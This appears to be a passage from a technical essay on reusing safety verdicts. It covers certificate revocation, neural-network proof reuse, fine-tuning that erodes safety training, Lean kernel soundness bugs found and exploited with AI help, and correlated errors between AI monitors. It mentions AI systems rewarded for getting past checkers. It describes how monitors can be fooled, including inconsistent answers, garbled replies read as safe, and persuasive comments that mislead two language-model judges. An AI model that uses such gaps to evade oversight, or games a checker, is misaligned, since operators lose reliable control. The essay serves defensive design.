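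Researchers quickly began looking for other support for results that had relied on ETH. Brunner, Demaine and Frei (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, estimate that there are hundreds if not thousands of these. They turn to a hypothesis proposed by Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt in 1990, which rules out algorithms that take 2^(*n*^*c*) steps for any fixed *c* below 1. The new algorithm doesn't contradict it. Where ETH excluded anything substantially faster than 2^√*n*, this hypothesis still excludes, for example, 2^(*n*^0.49). Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, lists bounds that survive under another assumption, which ETH implies but which could hold without it, and proves seven more. In de Kleer's terms, both papers add new sets of assumptions to the results' labels.

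Withdrawal was possible because papers in this field usually name their assumptions. Rechecking the proofs would not have found the problem. A theorem of the form "if ETH holds, this problem is hard" is still true, and a proof checker will still accept it, but nobody can now use it to conclude that the problem is hard. If somebody had added ETH to a Lean library as an axiom, that axiom and the new refutation would together prove everything, including 0 = 1, but Lean's axiom listing would show which theorems had used the axiom. Papers that cite one of the old bounds as a fact and never mention ETH are harder to find, because somebody has to follow the citations, much as the combined hashes track procedure calls.

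The record also has to name the specific assumption. Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that two other popular assumptions were disproved in the same month. One was that no algorithm finds three numbers that sum to zero in substantially fewer than *n*² steps, and Anthropic found an algorithm that takes about *n*^1.9992. If a record had listed only "standard hardness assumptions", no one could have used it to tell which results to withdraw. Gasarch suggests conjecturing *n*^1.5 as the new limit, though AI may beat that too.

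An overseer can also respond to an invalid verdict in ways other than withdrawing it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) lists four possible responses when the justification for an AI system's claim about a person fails: narrowing the permitted use, gathering more evidence, withdrawing the claim, or reconsidering the decisions based on it. Operators of a cache can easily overlook the last one. Removing a false clearance prevents its future use but doesn't stop the code it already let through from running.

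### Expiry dates and revocation

Nobody can withdraw a verdict until someone notices that a reason for it has failed, whereas an expiry date works even if nobody notices. The web has used both methods for decades. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a web certificate, which is a signed statement from a certificate authority that a particular cryptographic key belongs to the bank's address. The certificate contains the authority's verdict, its signature and an expiry date, but no evidence that a program could check. If a thief steals the key, the authority has to revoke the certificate within 24 hours of learning of the theft.

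Revocation has worked poorly because the browser has to find out that a certificate was revoked. It can ask the authority at every connection, but this takes time and shows the authority which sites people visit. Most browsers have connected anyway when no answer came, so an attacker who can block the answer can keep using a stolen key. Let's Encrypt, a large nonprofit authority, stopped answering such queries in 2025 and now only publishes lists of revoked certificates.

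The industry has therefore moved towards shorter certificate lifetimes. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules, voted to cut the maximum from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in 2027 and 47 in 2029. The vote also limits how long an authority may reuse a stored verdict about who controls an address when issuing later certificates. By 2029 that limit will be 10 days.

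If stored verdicts expire quickly, an overseer must make more fresh judgments, most of which will confirm the old verdict. Revocation adds little work when nothing happens, but it misses any change that nobody reports. An operator can use both. If the monitor can't reach the list of withdrawn verdicts, it should judge the request afresh rather than repeat the browsers' mistake.

### How long a clearance lasts

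A simple model helps with choosing a lifetime. Suppose that a share *p* of "safe" verdicts is wrong from the start, and that changes that make a safe subject unsafe arrive at random at a constant rate *r*. The chance that none has arrived after time *t* is e^(−*rt*), so the chance that a "safe" verdict of age *t* is still right is

(1 − *p*) e^(−*rt*)

With *p* = 0.5%, *r* = 1% a day and *t* = 30 days, this is 0.995 × 0.741, or about 74%. The initial error rate accounts for very little of the loss. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how strongly the result depends on *r*:

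| Harmful changes per day | After 7 days | After 30 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.8% | 96.6% | 90.9% |
| 1% | 92.8% | 73.7% | 40.5% |

An operator can also set the expiry time from the reliability they need. At the higher rate, verdicts must expire after 4.6 days to keep every reused clearance at least 95% likely to be right, or after about 12 hours for 99%. No expiry time gives more than 99.5%, because half a percent of the verdicts were wrong on the first day. The average is better than the worst case. If reuse is spread evenly over 30 days, about 86% of the reused clearances are right.

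The table can also show the value of revocation. Suppose harmful changes arrive at 1% a day, and the operator spots nine in ten of them and withdraws the affected verdicts at once. The changes the operator misses then arrive at 0.1% a day, so an unwithdrawn 30-day-old verdict has a 96.6% chance of being right, compared with 73.7% without revocation. If verdicts also expire after seven days, that chance never falls below 98.8% while a verdict is in use.

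Real changes don't arrive at a constant rate. A library may stay the same for months and then change three times in a week, so it may be better to count updates than days. An attacker who controls the library can also wait until the monitor has cleared the code and then publish a harmful version. The average rate of accidental changes doesn't predict when that will happen.

### Reusing proofs about neural networks

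When the subject is a neural network, its owner may change it without meaning to change what it does. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, and pruning removes some of them. Both reduce the resources needed to run the network. A proof about the original doesn't automatically cover the new version, but it can shorten the next proof.

The usual property is local robustness, which means that every image that differs only slightly from a given one gets the same label. A common kind of verifier works through the network layer by layer and computes a range for each neuron that is sure to contain every value the neuron could take on these images. If all values in the final ranges give the right label, the property holds.

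*Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) describes a method that stores a template, a region at a middle layer where every point leads to the right label. In a small example from the paper, one neuron computes 5*x*₁ + 5*x*₂, where *x*₁ lies between 0 and 0.1 and *x*₂ between 0.3 and 0.4, so its value lies between 1.5 and 2.5. If the first weight drops to 4, the range becomes 1.5 to 2.4, and a template that reaches 2.5 still contains it. If the weight rises to 6, the range extends to 2.6 and no longer fits in that template.

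The tool FANC first adjusts each template and confirms that it still leads to the right label in the later layers of the changed network. It can then use the template for many images, stopping at the middle layer whenever an image's ranges fit inside the template. The median speed-up was 1.55 times for quantized networks and 1.48 times for pruned ones.

Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, extend reuse to verifiers that always reach an answer given enough time. When the ranges are too wide to give an answer, such a verifier splits the problem into two cases, with a certain neuron active in one and inactive in the other, and keeps splitting until it can settle every case. These splits form a tree. When the network changes, their tool, IVAN, removes the splits that had helped little from the old tree, then starts with the cases at the ends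 of the remaining branches and proves each one again. In a small example, this takes three calculations instead of nine.

IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as starting from scratch for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. In the best case, the time fell from 76 seconds to under two. But the advantage shrinks as the network changes. Ugare and colleagues also altered every weight at random in five image classifiers:

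| Size of the random change | Speed relative to starting from scratch | Networks for which reuse was slower |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.29 to 1.97 times | None |
| 5% | 0.57 to 1.57 times | 1 of 5 |
| 10% | 0.57 to 1.05 times | 4 of 5 |

Ugare and colleagues say that even the 2% change alters the networks more than quantization, pruning or fine-tuning normally does. An old tree that fits the new network badly only slows the verifier. The verifier still proves every case on the new network, so an outdated tree can't produce a false clearance.

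The paper also proves how much the last layer alone can change with the old tree still guaranteed to work. Let *m* be the margin by which the old proof succeeded or failed, *h* the largest possible size of the signals entering the last layer, and *c* the size of the vector that defines the property. The old tree gives the same result as long as the total change in the weights is at most *m*/(*ch*). With a margin of 2, signals of size up to 10 and *c* = 1, the weights can change by a total of up to 0.2. The paper leaves the corresponding limits for changes throughout the network to future work.

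Later papers differ in how much they allow a network to change for such reuse. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) defines incremental verification as requiring the old and new networks to have the same architecture and similar weights. *MUC-G4* (2025) also covers pruned networks, whose structure has changed. It stores small sets of contradictory conditions, much like the lines a refutation actually uses, and looks for the same conflicts in the compressed network.

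Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) find in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* that templates sometimes make verification slower, even when the network stays the same and only the question changes. If a share *ρ* of the questions fits a template at layer *k* of *L*, the template saves at most *ρ*(*L* − *k*)/*L* of the work. When half the questions fit at layer 2 of 7, the most it can save is 36%, a speed-up of 1.56 times, not counting the time spent making and comparing templates. A template that covers many different questions must also allow for many neurons that may or may not be active, which often makes the ranges too wide to prove anything. Their tool tests a few questions first and skips templates if they seem unlikely to help. It was 1.13 times as fast as earlier template reuse.

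The largest network in the IVAN experiments had about 9,500 neurons, whereas large language models have billions of weights. Robustness also has an exact definition, but nobody has a comparable definition of a harmless answer.

### Why fine-tuning has no call graph

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, perhaps so that it answers customers in a company's style. If the model had good safety results before fine-tuning, the company would like to keep relying on them, since the new examples have nothing to do with safety.

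A programmer could justify keeping a stored verdict after an edit by showing that the code it covers never calls the edited procedure. That argument isn't available for a language model, because its weights aren't divided into procedures with contracts, and the same weights help to produce both a polite reply to a customer and a refusal to explain how to make a weapon. Ugare and colleagues note that program edits usually affect a small part of the code, while most updates to a network alter weights across one or more layers. The company can list exactly which weights changed, but nobody can derive from that list which behaviors stayed the same.

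Experiments confirm that the effects spread. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) sums up earlier studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples, or even on harmless ones, undid a model's safety training. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on harmless data in different languages and then made harmful requests. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. For Google's Gemma 3 with one billion parameters, the share of harmful requests that the model obeyed rose sharply with every language except Irish, and often doubled. Results differed for other models. This model is far smaller than those behind coding agents, so the doubling is not an estimate for them. It does show that fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the data is harmless and the original weights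 stay the same.

When a change to a model invalidates its clearance, some findings about it may still hold. *DataShield* (2026) compares the internal signals of models before and after harmless fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but had become more inclined to comply. An overseer that had stored the verdicts "recognizes harmful requests" and "refuses harmful requests" could have kept the first but would have had to withdraw the second.

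The overseer can test a model again after fine-tuning, but fine-tuning can also make the test less reliable. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) finds that the same kind of harmless fine-tuning can appear to make a model safer or less safe, depending on the benchmark and on who or what scores the answers. A model trained to answer only yes or no may lose the ability to write a coherent reply, so its safety test results can't be compared with earlier ones. It might score well because it can't explain anything, dangerous or not. *Lost in Refusal* therefore compares a safety model's scores with human labels and checks whether that model also reacts to a fine-tuned model's answers to harmless questions.

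### When a frontier model must be evaluated again

Developers of the most capable models change them constantly and can't repeat every evaluation after every change. Their policies have used a mix of limits on time and limits on change. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since revised, required a full assessment once a model had four times the effective computing power of the last one assessed, or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also covers changes in how a model is made available. It requires a new assessment if, for example, the company lets customers fine-tune a model or releases its weights, and the old report no longer reasonably applies.

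California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The law leaves each developer to explain how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

A company that builds on someone else's model depends on these decisions but often can't see the reasons behind them. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) consider a fictional robotics company that wants a frontier coding agent to write its product code. They conclude that such customers would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, a structured argument with evidence that it is safe, but that frontier developers don't currently provide one. They also raise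 three timing problems for a plan to take the agent out of service: the delay between detection and response, growth in the agent's abilities during the period a claim covers, and code that has already shipped in products.

The most detailed rules are in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models and requires a full risk assessment before release. After that, signatories run lighter tests at trigger points they define themselves, for instance by time, computing power or the tools available to the model.

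Signatories also have to update their report on a model if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the justification for accepting its risks no longer holds. The Code's examples include changes to the model, such as further training; changes to its surroundings, such as new tools or uses; and changes in the checking, such as much better evaluation methods or evidence that the old tests don't reflect real use. If a company makes the change deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. The Code combines this revocation with expiry by also requiring companies to send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions, including one for models that haven't changed.

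The rules are looser for companies that modify another company's model. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines normally treat such a company as the provider of a new model only if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of that but can still undo safety training.

The Code also lets a signatory rely on an earlier verdict about a different model if the new one is "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a particular risk. The earlier model has to qualify as a safe reference model. Normally that means it has been through the full assessment itself and its risks were acceptable, although a model released before the Code was published can also qualify. The signatory also needs enough information about the reference model, which it will have if it built the model. The new model then has to meet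 three conditions:

- The signatory foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin, on relevant lightweight benchmarks.
- The signatory knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk.

A model that meets these conditions for a given risk doesn't need independent outside evaluators for that risk. If it meets them for every risk the signatory has identified, it is also exempt from the six-monthly updates.

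This is reuse by similarity, with better protection than most caches have. The signatory compares the models separately for each risk, and the reference model must normally have been fully assessed, which limits long chains of comparisons. The weak point is the third condition, which covers only differences the signatory knows about. A fine-tuned model can score the same as its predecessor on tests of ability and still comply with twice as many harmful requests. The benchmarks will reveal this only if some of them measure compliance with such requests.

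The Code also covers what happens when a reference model loses its status, for example because new evidence shows that its risks were not acceptable. The signatory then has six months to find another reference model or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped, whereas Doyle's system would immediately withdraw the verdict that depended on the original model.

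## Errors in the checker and the value of a second one

When someone finds a bug in a checker, even its verdicts on correct proofs become doubtful. This happened to Lean's users several times in the summer of 2026, and one of the bugs was in a cache.

### How a cache led to a proof of False

Lean's kernel often has to check whether two expressions are equal by definition, meaning that unfolding definitions and calculating turns both into the same expression, as with 2 + 2 and 4. This check can be slow, so the kernel stored successful results in a union-find structure, which groups expressions known to be equal and merges two groups when the check finds that a member of one equals a member of the other.

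Three expressions, *v*₀, *v*₁ and *v*₂, are enough to show the bug, which has the number #14806:

1. If the kernel tests *v*₀ = *v*₂ first, the answer is no.
2. If it first tests *v*₀ = *v*₁, the answer is yes, and the two go into one group.
3. It then tests *v*₁ = *v*₂. The answer is yes again, so *v*₂ joins the group.
4. If it now tests *v*₀ = *v*₂, it finds both in the same group and answers yes.

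The second answer to *v*₀ = *v*₂ is correct. If *v*₀ equals *v*₁ and *v*₁ equals *v*₂, then *v*₀ equals *v*₂, even if the direct test can't show it. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), the test is sound but incomplete, so it never reports different things as equal but sometimes fails to recognize equal ones. The harm came from answering the same question differently at different times.

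The attack used recursors, which the kernel generates when a user defines a new data type. A recursor is the rule for induction and recursion on that type. It has its own type, which lists the arguments it needs, and a computation rule, which determines its result. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes a data type for which both parts depend on the same equality. When the kernel worked out the recursor's type, the equality check succeeded, so it required four arguments for one case, including the induction hypothesis. When it worked out the computation rule, the check failed, so it supplied only three.

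The attacker could control the two answers because the kernel consulted its groups only when the two expressions had the same hash. The attacker chose expressions whose hashes matched in the first calculation and differed in the second.

The mismatch made a proposition behave like Bool, the type whose two values are "true" and "false". Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so "true" became equal to "false". This gives a proof of False, Lean's name for a statement that should have no proof, and anyone with a proof of False can prove any other statement.

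The fix replaced the groups with a plain cache keyed on the exact pair. Stored yes verdicts for *v*₀ = *v*₁ and *v*₁ = *v*₂ no longer affect the check of *v*₀ = *v*₂. The kernel may still fail to recognize some equal expressions, but its answer no longer depends on earlier checks.

The developers also made the kernel check the recursors it generates, which it used to install unchecked. It now confirms that each computation rule gives a result of the type the recursor specifies, which catches this kind of mismatch whatever its cause.

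A learned overseer can fail in the same way without any chaining, because its answers can vary between runs. Suppose one step of a review queries the monitor about whether a change touches only documentation. The monitor returns yes, so the change skips code review. A later step repeats the query and gets a no, so it treats the change as code and publishes it as though someone had reviewed it. Either answer would have been safe if both steps had used it. A cache helps here, provided its key is exact and both steps read the same entry.

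Rechecking the stored proof with the same kernel wouldn't have exposed the error, because the affected versions generated the same faulty recursor when they replayed the exported proof. In the arena, four affected versions accepted the proof, ranging from 4.28.0 to a test version dated August 1. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the bug after finding it with the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then wrote two different exploits. An independent checker, nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, rejected both.

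### A false disproof that passed two checkers

A few weeks earlier, a second checker had failed to catch a wrong proof. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted the proof, although it was wrong, according to Lawrence Paulson's Machine Logic post *Why is it all in the kernel?*

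Leonardo de Moura's postmortem, much of which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, traces the bug to how Lean's kernel handled nested types, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. To handle such a type, the kernel generates an auxiliary one. If none of the outer type's fields used one of its parameters, that parameter was missing from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked what the user had supplied for it. An attacker could supply a nonsensical expression there and use it to prove False.

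nanoda did check that expression, but the version in use had a different bug. When an expression extracted a field from a structure, nanoda didn't verify the name of the structure's type. The false proof put an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in the place that Lean's kernel never inspected.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False on July 28, and the developers had a fix ready an hour after the report. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, which was repaired a week earlier, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) therefore advises anyone who may receive malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean. It adds that the kernel bug worked even against comparator, Lean's tool for checking untrusted proofs.

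It's unclear how the model found two bugs that fitted together. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that models had recently become strong enough to find the kernel bug. If he is right, bugs in different checkers may be found in quick succession, because the same new model can search all of them.

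### A bug that both checkers shared

The third bug, #14807, was in both programs. Lean must not let anyone extract data from a proof. Two proofs of the same proposition count as equal, so if one contained "true" and the other "false", extracting those values would make them equal. Before allowing an extraction, the kernel therefore checks whether it is dealing with a proposition, using a function called is_prop that computes the relevant type and checks whether it is Prop, the type of all propositions.

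Sometimes that calculation got stuck without a clear result, and is_prop then returned "no", which switched the protection off. After the fix, the kernel rejects the expression instead. The old function treated an unclear result as the more permissive answer. A monitor has the same flaw if it treats a garbled reply from its model as "nothing dangerous found".

One exploit combined this bug with the cache. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* describes how the cache first caused the kernel to accept something as a proposition, and is_prop later failed to identify it as one. Fixing the cache would have blocked that exploit, but another test in the arena reaches the same forbidden extraction without the cache. Fixing is_prop also took two attempts, because another file contained a copy of the old code.

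| Bug | Lean's kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| #14576, unchecked parameter | Fooled | Free of this bug, but an older version accepted the Collatz proof through another | Affected |
| #14806, chained equality results | Fooled | Rejected both exploits | Current version rejects the arena's test |
| #14807, stuck calculation read as "no" | Fooled | Fooled | Believed unaffected |

lean4lean, Mario Carneiro's checker, is a close adaptation of the official kernel. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that it probably shares some of the kernel's bugs and isn't really independent. It did share #14576. Yet on #14807 the adaptation apparently did better than nanoda, which uses a different approach. The history of a program's code is some guide to which bugs it shares with another, but an unreliable one.

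Other bugs were found in the same period. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) reports that Patrick Hulin found one with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol, but only malicious code running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists a dozen corrections and precautions. Two of the bugs, including #14576, could get a false proof past comparator unless the user had added an external checker such as nanoda.

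Lean isn't the only proof assistant to have had soundness bugs. Paulson notes that people have found them in Isabelle, which he helped to create, and in many others. In March 2026, a search assisted by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of False in Rocq. An overseer that relies on any proof checker should expect more such reports as models improve.

### What to recheck after a fix

A bug report doesn't show which old verdicts are wrong. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) says that bugs #14806 and #14807 need a deliberately constructed input and matter only for proofs from untrusted sources. Ordinary source code couldn't trigger #14576 either, because Lean's front end catches the bad expression before it reaches the kernel. A mathematician's old proof is therefore very unlikely to depend on any of these bugs. A proof deserves more suspicion if it comes from an AI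 system that was rewarded in training for getting past the checker.

The notes for the two releases with the fixes urge users to upgrade but don't announce a recheck of existing libraries. In practice, upgrading leads to a recheck, because a compiled .olean file works only with the version of Lean that made it. A project that moves to a repaired version has to recheck its proofs with the new kernel or download files from somebody who has done so.

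In the Lean Kernel Arena's November 2026 round, version 4.35.0 of the official kernel accepted Mathlib and the arena's other large libraries, and the current nanoda accepted Mathlib too. If a proof in that copy of Mathlib had relied on one of the three bugs, these repaired checkers should have rejected it.

This recheck was fast because Lean keeps the proofs. Mathlib has more than 270,000 theorems, according to Lean's slides from June, so the official kernel's 34 minutes average 7 or 8 milliseconds per theorem. A learned monitor that needs 1.57 seconds per review, like *SAFETY SENTRY*, would take 18 days to recheck a million old clearances one after another. The new verdicts would still contain whatever errors the repaired monitor makes.

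An operator can save some of this work if the flaw involves a recognizable feature. For example, if a monitor has overlooked links inside archives, the operator can search the log for clearances of code that unpacks archives and have only those judged again. To make this possible, each log entry must include the full input and the monitor's version.

Rocq's developers keep a public list of critical bugs. Each entry gives the affected versions, whether Rocq's separate checker had the bug too, and an estimate of the risk that someone ran into it by accident. A user with a stored proof can look up whether the version that accepted it had any of these bugs.

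Each false proof is also useful as a test. The November round of the arena used 97 invalid proofs, including the exploits for #14806 and #14807. Two smaller checkers, rpylean and nyaya, had accepted the #14806 exploit when the arena first listed their results, but no entry in the November round did. Operators can likewise keep every false clearance and test each new version of the monitor on them. A good score shows only that the monitor avoids known mistakes, since its developers will have worked on those cases.

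The reason for a rejection matters too. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* notes that the arena counts any failure of nanoda, including a crash, as a rejection. This is safe when deciding whether to accept a proof, but a crash is weak evidence that the checker would reject a similar proof that didn't make it crash.

### How much a second checker adds

Suppose an overseer accepts something only if two checkers both accept it. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of bad cases that each one misses. If the misses are independent, the pair misses a share *p*₁*p*₂. In general the share is

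*p*₁*p*₂ + *c*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *c* is the correlation between the two checkers' misses. It is 0 if a miss by one tells us nothing about the other, and 1 if they always miss the same cases. The formula follows directly from the definition of correlation, so it needs no assumption about how the checkers work.

With two checkers that each miss 5%, the results are:

| Correlation *c* | Bad cases that both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
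|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 48% |
| 1 | 5% | None |

If two checkers each miss 5% of cases, an operator who assumes their errors are independent will expect both to miss one case in 400. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, both will miss about one in 38, roughly ten times as many. The second checker still cuts misses by about half, which may be enough to justify using it.

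If the two miss rates differ, *c* can't reach 1, because the two checkers can't both miss a case more often than the better one does. With miss rates of 5% and 1%, the highest possible correlation is about 0.44. At that correlation, the other checker also misses every case that the better one misses, so the pair still misses 1% of cases and the operator might as well run only the better checker.

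A second checker can also add wrong blocks, because either of the two can stop a harmless action. If each blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, as Anthropic's full procedure did, the pair blocks between 0.4% and 0.8%, and the more their wrong blocks overlap, the lower the total. Ideally, the two checkers would wrongly block the same harmless actions but wrongly clear different harmful ones, though there is no obvious way to arrange that.

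### Programs written separately fail together

Engineers tried to make errors independent by having several teams write the same program separately and taking the majority result. This method, called N-version programming, was popular in the 1970s and 1980s for systems such as aircraft controls. Its advocates hoped that teams who never spoke to each other would make unrelated mistakes.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities used the same specification to write 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million inputs and compared their answers with a reference program's.

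Six of the programs never failed, and the others were right on more than 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. Eight failed together on two of those inputs. The students were not professional engineers, and a different problem could have given a different figure, but the experiment was large enough to rule out independence for these programs.

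Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation the year before. Some inputs are harder than others. Let *θ*(*x*) be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input *x*. If two versions come from separate programmers, the chance that both fail on that input is *θ*(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is

E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*)

The first term on the right is the value under independence. The second measures how much difficulty varies across inputs, and is zero only if every input is equally hard.

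For example, suppose no version fails on 90% of inputs, and half of all versions fail on each of the other 10%. The average failure rate is 5%. Two versions fail together on 2.5% of inputs (10% × 0.5 × 0.5), rather than the 0.25% expected if their failures were independent across all inputs. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.47, even though the programmers worked separately and their versions fail independently on any given input.

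The arena's results show the same pattern. Of the 36 entries in the November round, 15 correctly rejected all 97 invalid proofs, and nine wrongly accepted at least one. Six of those nine accepted the same invalid proof, which concerns nested types and the rule that proofs of the same proposition are equal. The nine made 29 wrong acceptances in total. If these had been spread at random across the 97 proofs, more than three would rarely have fallen on any one proof.

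Part of the reason may be shared origins. The six include two pairs that are presumably related: nanoclo and nanoclo-fortran, and metalean-slow and metalean-fast. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* says that kiota is not a fork of nanoda, which suggests that some of the others are. The 36 entries therefore provide fewer than 36 independent checks. Nested types are also difficult, as #14576 had already shown.

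Another link between the checkers is that they all have to agree with the official kernel. Breitner (2026), in *Lean Kernel Arena*, a discussion of the project, says that external checkers have no clear specification. At one point nanoda accepted theorem declarations that weren't propositions. This couldn't lead to a proof of False, but Breitner preferred that checkers agree even on such cosmetic points, since they have little besides the official kernel to go by. Bailey added the check. Agreement makes the checkers easier to compare, but a developer who copies the official kernel's behavior in unclear cases may also copy a mistake, which comparing the two programs won't reveal.

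In the same discussion, Breitner reports that writing tests for the arena had already exposed errors in both external checkers then available. The arena now has a separate category for corner cases that a checker may reasonably accept or reject. That seems the better policy where the answer doesn't affect soundness, because it lets developers make different choices.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different methods. The joint failure rate is then the product of the two average rates plus the covariance of the two difficulty functions. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the two checkers fail together less often than independent checkers would. This is a reason to choose a second checker that works differently, even if it is somewhat worse on its own. Lean's new check on generated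 recursors is a small example, because it tests the finished recursor instead of generating it a second time.

### What changes when someone is trying to get past both

These calculations apply to cases that nobody has deliberately selected. An attacker will look for cases that both checkers miss, so a joint miss rate of 0.25% gives little protection if the attacker can find one such case and submit it.

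The Collatz proof shows that unrelated bugs in two checkers can let a false proof past both, if the bugs are exploitable at the same time and one proof can contain both exploits. If an attacker knows of such a bug on 10% of days, independently for each checker, they know of bugs in both on 1% of days. The bugs won't be independent if one new AI model finds bugs in both checkers in the same week. An operator can reduce the overlap by installing fixes promptly, and users who had updated nanoda were protected from the Collatz proof.

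A second checker still makes the attacker do more work. Bug #14576 was enough to defeat Lean's kernel alone, but defeating both the kernel and the current nanoda would have required finding another bug in nanoda and combining the two. The OpenAI exploits for #14806 failed at this point. According to the slides from June, disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. It would have exposed #14806 if anyone had run both checkers on a proof that exploited it.

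Every disagreement between two proof checkers is worth investigating, because it means that at least one has a bug or is incomplete, or that they handle a corner case differently. Two learned monitors disagree often. If each misses 5% of dangerous actions and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they will disagree on nearly 5% of those actions, as well as on many harmless ones. An operator can't treat each of these disagreements as a bug report, but can send the disputed actions to a person or a slower check.

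### Correlated errors of language models

Language models have more reasons to make the same mistakes than Knight and Leveson's students did. The models train on much of the same text, their developers use similar methods, and some learn from other models' output.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

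Agreement is hard to interpret without a baseline, because two good models agree mostly by being right. Shashwat Goel and colleagues deal with this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Their measure compares the observed agreement, *a*, with the agreement *e* that one would expect from two models of the same accuracy whose errors were independent:

(*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

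Take two models that are each right on 95% of questions with four options. Independent models would both be right 90.25% of the time and would choose the same wrong answer about 0.08% of the time, so *e* is 90.3%. If the two actually agree on 95% of the questions, the measure is 0.48. An agreement rate of 95% sounds like strong confirmation, but nearly half of the possible agreement beyond chance is there because the models think alike. (The full measure uses the probabilities that the models give to each option, which makes it more sensitive than counting answers.)

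Goel and colleagues report that language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for the judged models' capability. They also report that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If that trend holds, then as an operator upgrades both monitors, each one's miss rate will fall, but the second will add less and less to the first.

Both studies relied heavily on multiple-choice questions. Deciding whether an agent may run a command is a different task, and the correlation there could be higher or lower. In Yang's test of AgentTrust, two judges from the same company agreed on a wrong verdict for only about two of 98 actions. That gives no sign of strong correlation, but the number is far too small to rule it out.

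An operator can estimate the correlation between the misses of their own two monitors, but needs many dangerous cases with known answers. At Anthropic's miss rate of 17%, two independent monitors would both miss 2.9% of such cases, and two with a correlation of 0.5 would both miss 9.9%. On the 52 real cases in Anthropic's test, that is one or two joint misses compared with about five, so a single test of that size could easily mislead. With a thousand cases, the difference would be 29 compared with 99. The cases should also include deliberate attacks, since a message written to fool language models may get past both monitors even if they miss different accidents.

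Choosing a model from another company probably helps, but Kim and colleagues' evidence suggests it helps less than one might hope. Littlewood and Miller's result suggests a larger change, giving the second check a different method or different information. For the upload code, one monitor could read the change while a test program runs the finished code on malicious archives in a sandbox and looks for files outside the upload folder. The test program will miss any attack that its archives don't contain, but it won't be affected by a persuasive code comment that might mislead two language models at once.

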